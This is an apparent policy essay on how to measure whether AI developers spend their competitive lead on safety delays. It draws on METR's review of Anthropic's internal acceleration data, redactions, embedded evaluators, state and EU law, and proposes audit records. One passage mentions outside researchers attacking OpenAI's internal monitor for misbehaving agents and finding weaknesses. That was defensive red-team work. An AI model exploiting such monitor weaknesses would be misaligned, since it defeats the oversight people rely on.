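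The reason for a delay is easy to overlook but can change the result. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release in June. NDTV describes the order as a block on releasing the model to foreigners, in force by 12 June and lifted on 30 June. Someone with only a list of dates might treat 30 June as the release date. With an earliest possible release of 15 March and GPT-5.6 Sol as the match, this would increase the measured safety delay from 86 days to 107 and the share of the lead spent from 74% to 92%, even though Anthropic didn't choose the extra 21 days. Similar restrictions later applied to Sol, so government action may have changed the date of the match as well.

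When dates and reasons are unavailable, a company's overall grade is a poor substitute, because a developer can score well on transparency or policy without having spent any of its lead on safety. Suppose one developer publishes its training dates, its test results and a detailed safety framework, then releases its model on the day its servers are ready. It deserves a high score, but its safety delay is zero. The invented developer from earlier sections, which gave up 60 days of a 121-day lead, would get a low score if it published nothing about its safety work.

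Good preparation can shorten delays. A company that built its safeguards while the model was training may have no reason to wait when training ends, whereas a careless company may discover a serious fault at the last moment and be delayed by two months. The careless company would have spent more of its lead on safety, but most people would prefer that the prepared company build the next model.

There may still be a connection between scores and delays. A company that has written down when it would stop is probably more likely to stop than one that has never considered it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two highest grades in the AI Safety Index, also announced the best-documented delays of 2026. But these companies also publish more, which makes their delays easier to notice. If DeepSeek had held a model back for two months and told nobody, no tracker would have recorded the delay.

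The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor safety practice. It could collect some of the missing information by using its existing survey to ask, about models at least a year old, when training ended, what release date the company first planned, when testers had access to the model, and why any date changed. Four of the nine companies did not respond to the last survey, so anyone averaging the answers would still need to put bounds on the average to account for missing responses.

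## What reviewers with inside access have found

Outside reviewers sometimes see what a developer leaves out of its publications. In the deepest review so far, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes much of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* translates its opening into German. The report describes models that Anthropic had trained but not released, though METR didn't set out to measure leads or delays. These unreleased models affect how much anyone can conclude from public scores.

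### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models and how much computing power it used. It also saw internal surveys and figures on headcount, code volume, and spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR's team, collecting data and doing some of the analysis.

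METR's main number comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 23 months at the earlier rate (95% interval 18 to 34 months).

The team's overall judgment was less precise. Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The statistical interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the scores, not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. METR worries that the index could overstate progress because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers,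 where AI may be improving unusually fast. METR also worries about the opposite error, because the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects grew.

The earlier period may also be a poor baseline, because there are reasons to think Anthropic's progress was unusually slow then. If the earlier rate was 20% below normal, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

The finding is more credible because METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, given that research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power. METR is now confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Its staff still disagree among themselves.

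### Models the public couldn't see

METR's data covered three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames and when they finished training: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

Anthropic gave METR codenames that differ from the ones it uses internally, and The Indian Express doesn't link any of them to a product. Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, could be Model 4, a smaller model trained with Model 4's help, or something unrelated. Any gap between training and release calculated by pairing the two would therefore be a guess.

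The months give a minimum age for Model 2. If it was still unreleased when METR finished on 29 October, it had existed for between 90 and 120 days, about twice the seven weeks for which the median model held first place on Epoch's index. This doesn't show that Anthropic held Model 2 back for safety, since the company may have found it too expensive to sell or moved on to Model 3.

Including the newest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for one of its Haiku models, to 1.9. The change is well within the margin of error, but over a year it adds up to 2.4 months of progress at the old pace, which is longer than most leads. With the internal models included, the data also no longer support the argument that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. According to Mowshowitz, someone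 looking only at public models could make that argument.

Anthropic's figures from the spring show how large the error can be. The company estimated that scores on its own index were rising by about 13.6 points a year before Mythos. Mythos Preview, which most customers couldn't buy, scored 5.8 points above that trend, compared with one point for the generally available Opus 4.7. The 4.8-point difference is about four months of progress at the old pace, and a chart of generally available models would have missed all of it.

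Hidden models change predictions of how long a current lead will last, but not the length of a release lead that is already over. At the industry's pace, closing the September gap between Anthropic's best public model and GPT-6 Astra would have taken as much as 2.4 months. If Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times that pace, it would have taken 1.3 months. Anthropic caught up in 19 days, so a faster pace explains only part of the prediction error. A model already finished in-house could explain the rest.

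METR has published this kind of data about only one developer, which is a problem for measuring the internal lead. Suppose two labs are equally advanced and each keeps its models in-house for 90 days before release. Public scores would correctly show no lead. If a reviewer revealed when the first lab finished its models, and outsiders compared those dates with the second lab's release dates, the first lab would seem to be 90 days ahead. Inside evidence about one lab can therefore make a comparison less accurate unless there is similar evidence about its rival.

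METR also listed a model called Unreleased 2022. This may be the first Claude, which Anthropic trained in the spring of 2022 and didn't release, but the match isn't confirmed. If it is, anyone could help test Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up a lead by waiting by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of the models rivals had released by the end of that year. A developer that keeps an old model can have it tested years later, which preserves some of the evidence about a past lead.

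### Pace is not caution

A developer can speed up and still give up part of its lead. Suppose a company works at 1.9 times its old pace for 46 weeks and stops completely for the other six. Over the year it makes as much progress as it used to make in about 87 weeks, so outsiders would see it accelerate even though the pause was real. A slow year wouldn't prove caution either, because the company might have run short of chips or ideas.

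Anthropic now loses more progress with each week it waits than it did a year ago. It may also lose more of its lead, but that depends on how much its rivals have accelerated, and METR examined only Anthropic.

The published summary of what METR saw doesn't include release schedules or reasons for delays. The closest item is a forecast of how good a future model will be. Anthropic redacted the more detailed list, so readers can't tell whether METR saw a schedule. METR also finished before November, when Anthropic had originally planned to start the pretraining run it postponed.

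### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might stop the acceleration, and METR's conclusions did depend on redacted material.

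METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers who can't see that evidence can't weigh it against other sources or reach a different conclusion, so the public has to trust METR's judgment more than METR thinks is ideal. METR added a table showing which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

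Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR is worried about. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

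His argument is strong for training methods and experimental results but much weaker for dates. A competitor learns little about how to train a model from knowing the month somebody else finished one. Anthropic let METR publish the months for Models 2, 3 and 4, and could presumably let a reviewer publish the original release date of an old model too.

Outside reviewers can correct a developer's own account even when their review is heavily redacted. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR read the public report, a private version and other non-public data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that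 was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The two weren't measuring quite the same thing, since Anthropic compared its pace with research done without AI and METR compared it with last year's pace. But METR's conclusion was about the report as a whole, and nobody outside could have reached it from the public version.

In the spring, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of automated research. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version, and METR published a second review that anticipated them, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). This review relied partly on nonpublic evidence and included an appendix on how it differed from the first. METR also asked Anthropic to survey more staff with better questions and to report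 evidence that gives earlier warning of faster progress.

METR's independence has limits. It doesn't accept payment for its reviews, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for some of its own research and engineering. This gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. The critical findings in both reviews suggest that this hasn't stopped METR from reporting problems, though outsiders can't know what it might have decided not to ask for.

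### Evaluators who stay inside

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies, and Anthropic's evaluators have started. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams. McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the eleven-week review, which began earlier.

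The embedded evaluators have better publishing terms than the reviewers did. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. Planned release dates don't obviously fall into any of these categories. The reason for a delay might count as privileged if that term covers legal advice and a lawyer wrote the memo explaining the delay.

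These evaluators could probably confirm a safety delay while it was happening by asking the engineers what was holding up the release. But their job is to assess risk, so they may have no reason to record when a model would otherwise have come out unless someone adds that to their task.

OpenAI has also given outsiders some access. In a project that METR lists as published on 22 October, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving agents, and found new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring. Such projects show how good a safeguard is, which helps in judging whether a developer used its time well, but they don't show when the developer did the work.

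Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the US Congress could also ask for more. The Trust, which exists to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the risk report. It hadn't done so for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, although METR later reviewed two sections. Mowshowitz has also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could cover the unredacted METR report and the schedules and emails that would show why a release date changed, though a committee might then keep them confidential.

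### What employees can add

Employees may know why a release was delayed, but METR's interviews show that they struggle to quantify what they observe. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had said about six times for Mythos 5.

Those numbers are hard to reconcile with a doubling of the company's pace. In July, working from public figures, METR (2026) guessed that Anthropic's research as a whole would move twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. If that relationship continued as a power law, researchers who were 12 times as productive would make research as a whole about four times as fast, which is twice the speedup METR found from the inside. Staff may sincerely overstate their gains. METR had suggested reasons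 for caution about similar figures based on code: AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, it helps most with low-value code that nobody would otherwise have written, and some people write code with AI because it's fun.

If people can misjudge their own work this badly, they probably can't say whether safety concerns delayed a launch by three weeks or six. They can report events more reliably, such as who asked for more time and what answer they got.

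California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some of these witnesses. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, when they report a danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Someone who knows that a model was delayed because servers weren't available may well work on infrastructure and not be covered, though more general whistleblower laws might still apply. An ordinary delay that a company misdescribes as caution also isn't a danger to the public, so reporting it wouldn't meet the first of those conditions.

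### What the law would reveal

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The regular reports on internal use that developers send to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so they could help only state officials determine when a model was first used.

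None of this requires a developer to reveal a planned release date or why it changed one. If a serious incident caused a pause, the developer may have to report the incident to the state within 15 days, which could confirm that something had gone wrong. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so inventing a safety delay might break it. A chief executive who sincerely misremembers why a model was late probably wouldn't break it, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

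New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It has the same gap on release plans.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to asking for a plan. Developers that sign it agree to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. An official who read successive estimates could see whether the date had moved. But the estimate is about capability, so a developer could meet it exactly and then hold the finished model for months. Developers also agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report before they put a model on the market. The report has to explain why the developer judged the risks acceptable and how it decided to release the model, but it doesn't have to explain an earlier decision to wait.

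| Source | Planned dates | Reasons for a delay | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's eleven-week review | Not in the published summary | Not in the published summary | METR; the public after redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly | Probably, if they ask | Evaluators; the public if they publish |
| Employees | If they know the schedule | Yes, as they remember them | Anyone they tell |
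| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Only if a reportable incident was the cause | State officials, and the public in part |
| EU Code of Practice | Forecasts of capability | Reasons for going ahead | The AI Office; the public may see summaries |

### The records an audit would need

The missing evidence is mostly ordinary paperwork, but a developer has to create it early. In June 2025, METR published its views on what companies should share so that outsiders can see the risks of frontier models. Its argument for examining those risks before release also applies to delays, because if record-keeping begins when training ends, the records won't show that a training run was postponed.

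An auditor would therefore need a plan written before training starts, with the expected dates for the start and end of training, server readiness and release. The developer could keep the plan secret and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. When the auditor opened the plan a year later, anyone could check that it was the original.

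The developer would also have to log every change to the plan on the day it happened, with the cause and the name of whoever asked for it. The invented developer planned to release its model on day 70 but released it on day 120, and a rival matched it on day 181. The log shows that late chips delayed the release to day 80, a dangerous fault found in testing delayed it to day 110, and a product redesign took the last ten days.

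If the redesign would have held up the release anyway, ordinary preparation would have lasted until day 90, so the safety delay took 30 days of a 91-day lead, or 33%. If the product team started the redesign only because the repair gave it time, the model could have been released on day 80, and the safety delay took 40 days of a 101-day lead, or 40%. The log isn't enough to tell which is right, but without it the share could have been anything from 0% to 66%.

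Records of how the developer used its computing power would help to check the log. If the log lists late chips as the reason for a delay, these records should show that the developer lacked the capacity to serve customers until day 80, and wasn't using the chips for research instead. They would need to separate customer use, internal use, safety, capability research, and work that serves both safety and capabilities. Logs of internal use would show when staff first had the model, how many used it and for what. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a developer that gave up 30 days of sales also gained a month's head start on its next model.

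An auditor would need the same records from the rival to calculate an internal lead. One organisation might then hold the secret schedules of two competitors, which would make it an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors could reduce this risk by leaving the plans and logs on each developer's systems and taking away only the few dates they need. They wouldn't have to publish those dates. For the invented developer, they could report that it spent between 33% and 40% of its release lead on safety, and a competitor would learn almost nothing about its schedule.
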